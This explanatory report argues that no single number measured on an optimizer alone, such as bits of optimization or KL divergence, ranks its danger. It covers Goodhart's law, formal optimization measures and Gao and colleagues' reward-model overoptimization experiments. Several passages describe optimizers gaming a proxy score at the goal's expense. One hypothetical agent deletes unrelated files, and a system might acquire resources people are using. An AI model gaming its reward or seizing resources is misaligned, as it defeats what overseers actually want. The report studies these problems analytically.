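# Why no single number captures how dangerous an optimizer is

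## What it would mean for one number to measure an optimizer's danger

An optimizer is a process that raises the probability of outcomes that rank high on some objective. Natural selection is an optimizer, and so is much commercial software. People who argue about AI risk often speak of how much optimization a system applies, as if every optimizer could be placed on one scale and became dangerous past some point on it. Possible measures include the computation used to train a system and the length of the tasks it can finish. Such a number would have to compare systems as different as an ad ranker, a trading program and a language-model agent.

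An ad ranker chooses which advertisement fills a slot on someone's screen. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes an auction each time a user can see an ad. The result depends on the advertiser's bid and a model's prediction of how the user will respond. The ranker has milliseconds to sort thousands of ads, according to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026). Its direct effect is on which ads people see.

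A market-making program, a common kind of trading program, offers to buy and sell the same asset and tries to earn the difference in price while keeping its own holdings near zero. The program in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this. High-frequency traders act much faster than any ranker. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that in London Stock Exchange data from autumn 2015, traders raced for the same trade about once a minute in each FTSE 100 stock, and the races were typically over within 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These programs affect prices and other traders' profits, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets.

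In a language-model agent, a language model picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action. A run may take seconds or many hours, depending on the task. The agent's objective comes partly from training and partly from the instructions for each job. For example, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that optimizes the infrastructure supporting the company's own ad models. An agent can affect whatever its tools can reach, which may be one folder of code or the open internet.

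### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each of these systems optimizes a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want from the system. Meta reports the gains from its newer ranking models in clicks and conversions (purchases and other actions an advertiser wants), but a click is at best a sign that the ad was worth someone's time.

Proxies tend to fail under pressure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control, and the observation now goes by the name of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the general reason: optimization magnifies small gaps between the stated goal and the real one. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* has a basketball example for each:

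- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who may be 6'3".
- Extremal Goodhart: at extreme values of the proxy, the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart: pushing on the proxy leaves the goal where it was, because the proxy never caused the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.
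- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with its own aim acts to exploit the proxy. Players who want a professional contract lie about their height.

These mechanisms respond differently when someone optimizes the proxy harder. Under purely regressional Goodhart, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, but it turns out less good than it looked. Under extremal Goodhart, optimizing harder can make the outcome worse. Adversarial Goodhart depends heavily on what another agent wants and whether that agent knows the proxy, and Manheim and Garrabrant give a model in which even weak selection by such an agent hijacks the outcome. But they also write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on the amount of power directed at the proxy, which is close to the assumption behind measuring danger on a single scale.

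### What the claim is, exactly

Danger here means the expected severity of the harm a system would cause in a given setting, including irreversible harm. Someone who knew the probability and severity of every possible outcome could multiply the two for each outcome and add the results to get a single number. If severities fit on one scale, which is arguable, that number captures danger by definition, so this report's claim cannot be that no such number exists.

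An optimizer's expected harm depends on its objective and its setting, including what the system can affect, who is monitoring it, and whether anyone can undo the damage. The numbers people propose describe only the optimizer. The claim at issue is that no number measured on the optimizer alone ranks systems by how dangerous they are.

It is reasonable to want such a number, since information was also a vague idea until Claude Shannon gave it a unit, the bit, that works the same way for any message. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) asks whether optimization could be given a similar unit. It might be possible, but a message's size in bits doesn't depend on whether the news is good, and a unit of optimization could easily fail to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in the same way.

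A small formal model makes this concrete. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer as a map that takes three inputs: a number k for "optimizing power", a target that assigns a value to each state of the world, and the starting probabilities of those states. The map returns new probabilities. At k = 0 nothing changes, a higher k never lowers the target's expected value, and as k goes to infinity the probability piles up on the states with the highest target values. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's starting probability p(x) by an exponential in its target value g(x) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

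$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

Their worked case is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Its values agree with people's on three of the four settings.

| Setting of the junction | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
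| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the four settings start out equally likely and a Boltzmann optimizer runs at k = 10. The formula then gives a collision about once in 9,000 times for an optimizer with people's values and about 70% of the time for one with the agent's values, although both have the same power. An optimizer's goal therefore can't be inferred from its strength. Even a goal close to people's values can be dangerous. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, an error about a single state is enough for a catastrophic target to exist. The theorem concerns what could slip through training and does not estimate how often it would.

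Few people would dispute that an optimizer's danger depends on the mismatch between proxy and goal as well as on its power. But even when that mismatch is held constant, a more powerful optimizer is not necessarily more dangerous.

At the junction, with the agent's values, equal starting odds and k = 1, the Boltzmann optimizer causes a collision about 31% of the time. The definition also allows an optimizer that jumps straight to its highest-scoring state at any k above zero, which causes a collision every time. This difference may mean only that k is badly calibrated across the two, but the proxy score actually achieved doesn't determine the danger either. Two controllers can have the same mismatch, junction and achieved score when only one of them causes collisions. One could always send both trains straight, for an average score of 0.9 on the agent's scale. The other could cause a collision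 two times in three and otherwise turn only the second train, which also averages 0.9.

A toy junction can be designed to produce a chosen result, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found something milder in real language models. They optimized the models against a proxy, a small model that scores answers, and checked the results with a larger "gold" scoring model that stood in for human judgment. One method was reinforcement learning, and the other was drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With the same proxy and gold model, the two methods reached different gold scores at an equal KL divergence (a measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the original's). They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods.

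This doesn't rule out every candidate number. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold score. The differences were in the quality of answers, which is some way short of danger.

Holding the mismatch between proxy and goal constant is also harder than it sounds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, only a weak form of Goodhart's law appears. When the errors and the goal both follow power laws and extreme errors are more common than extreme goal values, a higher proxy score among the top-scoring options goes with a lower goal value. Two proxies could therefore track the goal equally well in everyday cases but differ greatly in how well they track it under hard selection.

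These cases all have the same form, which gives a test for any proposed number. The number fails if two systems share it but differ in danger, or if one system gets different numbers depending on how someone measures it.

Parameter count is a poor measure of danger because models of the same size can do very different things. Meta (2026) describes an ad-ranking model at the scale of a trillion parameters, with computation per token comparable to that of top language models. The ranker scores ads, while a language model of equal size can write and run code if given the right tools. Measured gains are hard to reduce to one number. Meta credits its recent ranking advances with contributing to a 6% rise in conversions on Instagram, and to a 3% rise in conversions and a 3.5% rise in ad clicks on Facebook. It is not obvious which of these figures should count as the strength of the improvement.

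A single pair of systems ranked in the wrong order can show that a number doesn't order all systems by danger, but it can't rule out a correlation. The number might rank many pairs wrongly and still be higher, on average, for more dangerous systems. Outside toy models, the test also requires someone to judge the danger of both systems by other means first.

### Three claims about a threshold

A danger threshold is a value on some scale that supposedly separates systems that can cause catastrophe from those that can't. People use the phrase for three different claims.

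1. Any system above t is catastrophic. One harmless system above the line refutes this.
2. Any system below t is safe. One dangerous system below the line refutes this.
3. Any system above t deserves a closer look. No single system refutes this. It needs only that danger be common enough above the line to repay the cost of looking.

The first two claims are independent, so evidence for one often doesn't support the other. If t is extremely high, the first may well be true while the second is badly wrong. Bits of optimization measure how improbable a result at least this good would have been by default. *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines a single switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing that switch from an unknown position into a chosen one takes only one bit, which counts against the second claim for this measure. The third claim is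 much more modest, and laws that impose duties based on training compute need little more than that.

In the junction model, the k at which a collision becomes more likely than not depends on the starting odds. With the agent's values and equal starting odds, this threshold is about 4.3. If the collision instead starts with a probability of one in a million, and the other three settings share the rest equally, the threshold rises to about 127. So k ranks the danger within one junction and one method of optimization, and a threshold exists there, but that threshold isn't a property of the optimizer. Cross and colleagues name no finite threshold. They call a target catastrophic when it drives human value to its minimum as k goes to infinity.

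### Two inferences from deployed systems

Experience with ad rankers seems to support two opposite conclusions. One is that hard optimization is evidently not that dangerous, since rankers optimize hard at enormous volume and nothing catastrophic has happened. The other is that stronger systems will do far more harm, since rankers are weak optimizers and already do some.

Both arguments start from the same rankers, which count as strong in the first and weak in the second. The first applies the rankers' safe record to language-model agents, which works only if rankers are at least roughly level with agents on some scale. The second works only if rankers are well below agents and harm grows along the scale. Both therefore assume a common scale, and much depends on which number is used for it. Meta's ranker is comparable to large language models in parameter count but very weak in the range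 of things it can do, since it only chooses among ads that other people wrote.

The evidence on harm doesn't settle the matter either. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) presents real-world cases of metrics going wrong, which supports the second argument. But it also argues that the online environment and current business practices, both part of the setting, make the failures worse. Ordinary harm also differs from catastrophe. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) reviews several well-known papers on Goodhart's law and notes that none directly aims to find models that would be informative about extinction.

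Either conclusion could still be right. To support the first, one could identify what has kept rankers from catastrophe, perhaps their narrow choice of actions, and check whether agents have it too. The second needs a mechanism that explains the harm and that agents share. One candidate is the strong form of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives results suggesting that it may apply to essentially any algorithm in a complex environment that the algorithm changes. That might cover both a ranker whose choices shape what users click next and an agent that rewrites the code it is working in. How much worse the agent's case would be depends on how its proxy errs at the extremes and on what its tools can reach.

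## Counting optimization in bits

A scale that covers ad rankers, trading programs and language-model agents needs a unit that doesn't depend on what any of them is trying to achieve. Improbability is one candidate. The measure in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes, worst to best by the optimizer's own objective. It also needs a default distribution, the probability of each outcome had the optimizer not acted. An outcome's score is then

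$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

Here p(y) is the default probability of outcome y, and the sum covers x and every outcome ranked equal to or above it. Each additional bit halves the total probability of these outcomes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong illustrated the measure with eight equally likely outcomes. The default probability of doing at least as well as the second-best outcome is 2/8, so a system that achieves the second-best outcome scores 2 bits. The best outcome is worth 3 bits and the fourth-best is worth 1 bit.

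The bit count uses the optimizer's own ranking of outcomes. If all four settings at the railway junction are equally likely, a controller with people's values scores 2 bits for sending both trains straight, and one with the agent's values scores the same for causing a collision. If the collision had a default probability of one in a million, it would score about 20 bits, but the damage would be the same.

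Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can calculate the measure's exact value for most real problems, and he compared it to exact Bayesian updating, a standard that practical methods approximate. In the comments he added that he doesn't equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. He defines intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, so it also depends on the resources a system uses and the range of problems it can handle. His follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes an older definition by the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, in which intelligence is the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in a search space that looks immense to observers. That definition includes speed, which the bit count leaves out, and explicitly makes the size of the space depend on the observer.

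### What the score depends on besides the optimizer

Following a point by Tim Tyler, Armstrong imagined a program that has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits and every number is equally likely by default, 0 is the best of 10 billion outcomes, and the program scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66. The score doubles because there are many more outcomes worse than 0, even though the program is the same and its job is no harder.

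In another example, a commenter on mattmacdermott's post about measures of optimization compared two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits. The commenter found this odd, and it is odd if bits are supposed to measure skill. It is less of a problem if they are supposed to measure danger, since a system that can cause a disaster by pressing a button is no safer when the button is easy to press. Armstrong similarly thought it was correct for a foolish king to outscore a brilliant peasant, because the aim was to measure the power a system actually has.

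Armstrong was more worried about difficult goals. He could imagine one system that wants to write a brilliant sonnet, and an otherwise identical one that wants to write a brilliant sonnet while located in the Andromeda galaxy. The first succeeds and scores many bits. The second is stuck on Earth, and if nothing short of Andromeda counts, its sonnet ranks no higher than any other failure and scores zero. Armstrong called the second system "plausibly more dangerous". He didn't explain why, but a system that needs to cross intergalactic space has a clear reason to acquire resources that people are using. One commenter objected that the harder goal is a smaller target and should therefore take more bits. That is true of a system that reaches the goal, but until then its score stays low, even when people might still want a warning.

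Armstrong also considered scoring a system by what it can achieve when people are trying to stop it. A powerful system with a nearly impossible goal would still score low, so he wondered whether the difference between the unopposed and opposed scores might be a better guide. This difference is a closer measure of danger because it takes some account of the setting. But suppose one system scores 20 bits whether or not anyone resists it, and another has a hopeless goal and scores zero both times. The difference is zero for both, although resistance is useless against the first and, at least for now, unnecessary against the second. We need both scores to tell them apart, and the opposed score also depends on who is resisting and how hard they try.

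All of these scores depend on the default distribution, which can be hard to define. A complete description of an outcome includes whether the system exists, so no world without the system is strictly the same as a world with it. Anyone who says that the system reached one of eight outcomes that were equally likely without it has to decide which worlds count as the same "apart from" the system. Armstrong thought this would require grouping worlds by some coarser description. That is easy for a thermostat, but it is unclear what the coarser description should be for a system with large effects on everything around it.

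The discussion under mattmacdermott's post includes the example of a robot that tidies a room. Someone who thinks the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot will credit the robot with 11 bits, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million will credit it with about 20. A commenter objected that working out the right default "is the entire problem, basically", since it amounts to knowing what makes some tasks harder than others. The reply was that an experiment can settle it, by setting up the same messy room with and without the robot and recording what happens each time.

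Counting runs without the robot works for outcomes that sometimes happen by default. An experimenter would need thousands of runs to see an outcome with a probability of 1 in 2,048, and about a trillion to see one worth 40 bits. For most harms that people worry about, nobody could run the experiment even once. The default probability then comes from a model of the world, and two careful people could use different models.

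### Three systems on the same scale

Bits are attractive as a common unit because they add across independent processes. In Armstrong's example, a system hits a target that had a default probability of 1/4 in one process and 1/8 in another. The default chance of doing at least that well in both is 1/32, which is 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits from the first process and 3 from the second. In principle, someone could add up the bits for everything an optimizer does and compare the totals.

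The numbers in the following table are invented, and each assumes that all the options were equally likely by default.

| System | Task | Bits per choice | Choices | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad ranker | Picks the best of 1,024 ads | 10 | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Trading program | Picks the best of 1,024 orders | 10 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Language-model agent | Finds the one plan in 2⁴⁰ that works | 40 | 1 | 40 |

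On this count, the ranker is 250 million times as strong an optimizer as the agent. The arithmetic is right in that random selection would have only a 1 in 2^(10 billion) chance of matching all the ranker's choices. But those choices don't build on one another. Each puts one of 1,024 existing ads into one slot, and a ranker with a much higher total would still only fill slots. All of the agent's 40 bits go into a single plan. The plan might be a faster way to compile some code or a working way to break into somebody's server, and the two score the same if they are equally rare among the possible plans.

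Counting bits per choice doesn't measure danger either, though it ranks the agent first, which may look more sensible. The harmless compiler plan would still outscore the one-bit switch that decides the fate of the world. There is also no fact about which count is correct, as Yudkowsky noticed with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers optimized once, when they built it, but someone who scores the machine game by game credits it with new bits every time it plays. If we count only the programmers' work, the ranker's billion choices are one achievement by the engineers who wrote it.

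In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Alex Altair proposed that "optimization power" should mean bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. If the ranker makes its billion choices in a day, it produces about 116,000 bits per second. An agent that takes ten hours to find its plan produces one bit every fifteen minutes. Speed can add to danger because people have less time to step in, but here dividing by time mostly gives higher scores to systems that make small decisions quickly.

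The totals also depend on the assumption that choices are independent. A trading program's order can change the price its next order gets, so the probability of a whole day's results isn't the product of the individual results' probabilities. Correcting for this would change the totals, but it probably wouldn't make them a ranking by danger, because the formula would still leave out how bad the outcomes are.

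### Putting utilities into the measure

The bit count uses the order of the outcomes and ignores how far apart their utilities (their numerical values to the system) are. In Armstrong's eight-outcome example, the best outcome has a utility of 7 and is worth 3 bits. He pointed out that it would still be worth 3 bits if its utility were ten trillion. Danger depends on severity as well as probability, so this is a serious omission, and several people have tried to fix it.

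The repair is awkward because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Someone who doubles all of a system's utilities, or adds 100 to each, has described the same preferences, and a good measure shouldn't change. One formula in mattmacdermott's post gets around this by weighting each outcome by its default probability times the amount by which its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. The score is then minus the logarithm of the share of the total weight that belongs to outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The trouble is that the score depends on which outcome is the worst. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The best scores 0.81 bits. Add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening, and the same result scores 1.58. (The post claims that such an addition can push the score arbitrarily low. Working through the formula shows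 it rising instead, toward the ordinary bit count, but the sensitivity is real and is a good enough reason to reject the formula.)

The post also discusses a construction by John Wentworth, which converts a utility function into a probability distribution so that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing a quantity measured in bits. The difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utility, so the construction only relabels the original numbers, and doubling the utilities doubles the difference in bits.

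In August 2023 MacDermott and a co-author explained why these attempts kept running into the same difficulty. They asked for a score that depends on the default distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and a utility function, and they wrote down six conditions for it:

- A small change in any of the three inputs changes the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
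- Adding the same constant to all utilities leaves it alone too.
- An action scores zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- An action with higher expected utility scores strictly higher.
- A random mixture of two actions scores the corresponding average of their scores.

They proved that a score meets all six only if it is the expected utility itself, shifted so that the default scores zero and divided by some choice of unit. For example, the unit can be the gap in utility between two fixed outcomes, x₁ and x₂:

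$$\text{score} = \frac{E_{\text{action}}[u] - E_{\text{default}}[u]}{u(x_1) - u(x_2)}$$

The last condition means that an action's score is an average of scores for individual outcomes, and the fifth means that these averages must rank actions exactly as expected utility does. By a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two sets of numbers whose averages always give the same ranking can differ only in their zero and their unit. The fourth condition then fixes the zero. The proof doesn't rule out that a clever choice of unit, one that depends on the default in some subtle way, might still produce an informative measure, but the paper treats the result as moderately strong evidence that no such measure exists. The score was also meant to be interesting, meaning that it should reveal something that is hard to see from the utilities directly, and rescaled expected utility doesn't do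 that.

Yudkowsky's measure isn't a rescaled expected utility, so it has to break at least one condition, and it breaks three. It can jump when two outcomes swap places in the ranking, it doesn't give zero for doing nothing, and it can prefer the worse of two actions. The authors' example of the last failure uses the same three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4:

| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Expected utility | Expected bits |
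|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Option A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Option B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.79 |

Option A always produces the middle outcome. An outcome at least that good had a default probability of 2/3, so option A scores 0.58 bits. Option B produces the best outcome half the time, for 1.58 bits, and the worst outcome the other half, for zero bits. On average, option B scores more bits than option A, although its expected utility is lower. The default row shows that option B also has lower expected utility than not acting, while option A, the only improvement on not acting, scores fewer bits than not acting does. If the utilities stood for progress toward some harmful goal, ranking the two systems by bits would put the less effective one first.

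Scott Garrabrant, who wrote the taxonomy of Goodhart effects described earlier, suggested dropping the condition about mixtures. His measure asks how little someone would have to disturb the default distribution to do at least as well as the action did. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score of an action that improves on the default is

$$\min_{q\,:\,E_q[u]\,\ge\,E_{\text{action}}[u]} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

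where p is the default and q ranges over all distributions with at least the action's expected utility. An action that makes things worse gets a negative score, the least disturbance needed to bring its results back up to the default's level. On the three-outcome example, option A scores about 0.14 bits and option B about −0.02, which is the right order. The measure meets the other five conditions.

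The drawback is that a single outcome no longer has a score. Suppose the default is a fair coin toss between success and failure. One action leaves the odds at 50% and scores zero. Another guarantees success and scores infinity, because the formula treats reducing a possible outcome's probability to zero as an infinite disturbance. A random mixture of the two succeeds 75% of the time and scores about 0.2 bits, although the average of their scores is infinite. An investigator therefore can't score an incident just from what happened, and would need to know the whole range of things the system might have done.

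Garrabrant's measure also doesn't count changes that didn't help the system reach its goal. This makes sense for measuring how well a system pursued its goal, but much of the harm an optimizer does may come from changes it had no need to make. If an agent's objective doesn't depend on a thousand unrelated files, the agent gets the same score for fixing one line of code whether or not it also deletes those files.

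### Later attempts

Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) keeps Yudkowsky's formula and the bare ranking. It calls the score of a single state its absolute optimization and the difference between two states' scores their relative optimization, so a system gets credit only for moving up the ranking. In one example, a rocket brings samples home from another planet. Somebody who knows nothing about the rocket might use a baseline in which it is equally likely to end up anywhere in the surrounding space, which makes its safe arrival extremely surprising. Somebody who knows how much fuel it carries would consider only the places it could reach, and would count fewer bits. Altair accepts that there is often no objective baseline, and that the calculation is hard for any realistic system.

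Altair's toolbox draft subtracts the average gain over a range of starting conditions, to correct for what would have happened anyway. He also considers how much of the starting state someone could change before the optimization stopped. This bears directly on danger because it is close to the question of how hard a system would be to interrupt. Altair doubts there is a single intuitive measure of it. Flipping one bit in a computer's memory might destroy the whole effect, while moving a particle on the other side of the world does almost nothing, and it isn't clear how to put such different changes on one scale.

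*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) is more sceptical of rankings. It points out that even in a world without chance, someone has to choose when to measure, or how to combine the states a system passes through. With chance involved, a ranking is often not enough to tell which of two systems did better. Suppose five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. One system gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Nobody can say which did better without knowing how much worse A is than B. Converting ranks into bits gives an answer only if bits are treated as a reward whose expected value is to be maximized, which turns the ranking into a utility function.

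Another approach measures how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes the system is pursuing a given utility function with some level of competence, and the other assumes it acts at random. The score is how much better the first prediction does, on a logarithmic scale. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. If it always does so, it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is equivalent to 1 bit. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for a system that can't affect the utility.

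This avoids having to imagine the world without the system, because the comparison is with the same system choosing at random. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues chose to count reliably avoiding a goal as equally goal-directed. The highest possible score is the sum, over all of a system's decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. If the agent's plan counts as a single decision, the limits for the three invented systems are 10 billion, 10 million and 40 bits, the same as the totals in the earlier table. MacDermott and colleagues explain that larger problems allow higher scores because the measure counts evidence that behaviour is goal-directed, and a system that makes more decisions gives more evidence. A billion ad choices may be overwhelming evidence that a ranker pursues clicks, but they don't show what that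 pursuit could lead to.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that authors use "goal-directedness", "coherence" and "agency" differently, so scores under these names may not measure the same thing. It also discusses POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. POWER comes closer to capturing Armstrong's worry about Andromeda, because a system that has gathered money and computers scores highly before it has achieved anything. The score still depends on which goals someone includes in the average.

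### When bits do allow a comparison

Bits are still useful for comparing two systems on the same task. If the list of outcomes, the ranking and the default are the same for both, the system that scores more bits has the higher-ranked result. For example, two agents trying to speed up the same program from the same starting version can be compared this way, even if nobody can calculate their exact scores. This is what Yudkowsky meant by a standard to approximate, and it is enough for much of what engineers do with such measures.

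Bits can also help show that an optimizer is present, since a very improbable result that suits some objective is evidence that something was aiming for it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that this inference also depends on what an optimizer would probably have done. If any optimizer that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though that result had less than a one in a thousand chance of happening by default.

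More recent single-number measures also get their comparability by fixing the task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test in which AI systems have to work out unfamiliar game-like environments, scores them by the number of actions they need, relative to people in the same environments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reduces skill at choosing hypotheses to one parameter β between 0 and 1. With probability β an agent picks the best hypothesis in a pool, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the pool is any good, its chance of a useful pick at each step is

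$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

An agent with β = 0.5 therefore finds useful hypotheses at least half as fast as a perfect chooser, however rare they are. This holds only for a fixed pool in which every hypothesis takes the same time to test. Giving an agent a laboratory, faster tests or access to someone else's data could affect what it finds much more than raising β would, without changing β.

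## Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning compared by KL divergence

Counting bits of optimization requires a default distribution, which describes what would have happened without the optimizer. Choosing one is unusually easy for language models because developers usually train a model first and then optimize its answers further, so the starting model can serve as the default. Anyone with access to the starting model can sample as many answers as they like and calculate each one's probability.

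Researchers often measure the further optimization by its KL divergence from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the probability of answer y under the starting model and π(y) for its probability after optimization. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

KL divergence is the average, over the answers the optimized model gives, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If an optimizer keeps only the top thousandth of the starting model's answers and doesn't change their relative odds, each surviving answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That is about 10 bits, the same as the bit count for landing in the top thousandth.

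KL divergence also covers optimizers that change the probabilities of outcomes without ruling any out. Unlike the bit count, it is zero for an optimizer that does nothing. It counts every change to the model's answers, whether or not the change helped, whereas Garrabrant's measure used KL divergence to find the smallest change that would have been enough.

### The cost of picking the best of n answers

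Best-of-n sampling, the simpler of the two methods that Gao and colleagues compared, draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If no two answers tie and each answer is very improbable, the KL divergence from the starting model depends only on n.

Describe each answer by u, the fraction of the starting model's answers that score below it. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's u is nuⁿ⁻¹. For a single draw the density is 1, so nuⁿ⁻¹ is also how many times likelier an answer at that position has become. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio:

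$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\left[\ln n + (n-1)\ln u\right]du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the winner. By this formula, picking the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 therefore adds only about 4 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n sampling can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the model is unlikely to repeat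 itself in n draws, which is typical of long answers, but it can be badly wrong for a yes-or-no question.

### How the true score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far someone can optimize against a proxy before quality suffers. Human raters would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters judged which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these judgments and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimized a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely.

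Typically, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Simple curves fit these results when expressed in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Their constants, α and β, differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
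| Location of the peak | d = α/(2β) | ln d = α/β − 1 |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β times d at the peak |
| Gain back to zero | 4 times the peak's KL divergence | about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence |

The constant β controls how strongly the curve bends back down, and it shrinks as the proxy gets larger. If a better proxy halved β and left α unchanged, the best-of-n curve would peak at four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, and they say the formula probably doesn't hold there.

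The curves show averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was a sponge, which is right and had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. The extra sampling eventually raised the gold score, but a person would probably have chosen the sponge. The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the two differ.

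### Equal KL divergence, different changes

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach peak performance and to decline from it. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting model, and its KL divergence grows roughly with ln n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model produced by the previous step, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Because of this difference, Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL divergence.

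Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, help explain the difference. They measure win rate, which is how often an optimized answer beats one from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling wins n/(n + 1) of the time, and they show that no method with the same KL divergence can do even one percentage point better. A trained model that has a much higher KL divergence but a similar win rate is presumably changing its answers in ways that don't help them win. When Gui and colleagues trained models, they found large differences in answer length that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect.

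A change can be large in KL divergence and still be harmless. Suppose a starting model opens one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly", and an optimized version opens every answer that way. The optimized version's KL divergence from the starting model is at least 6.9 nats, which is more than picking the best of 1,000 answers produces.

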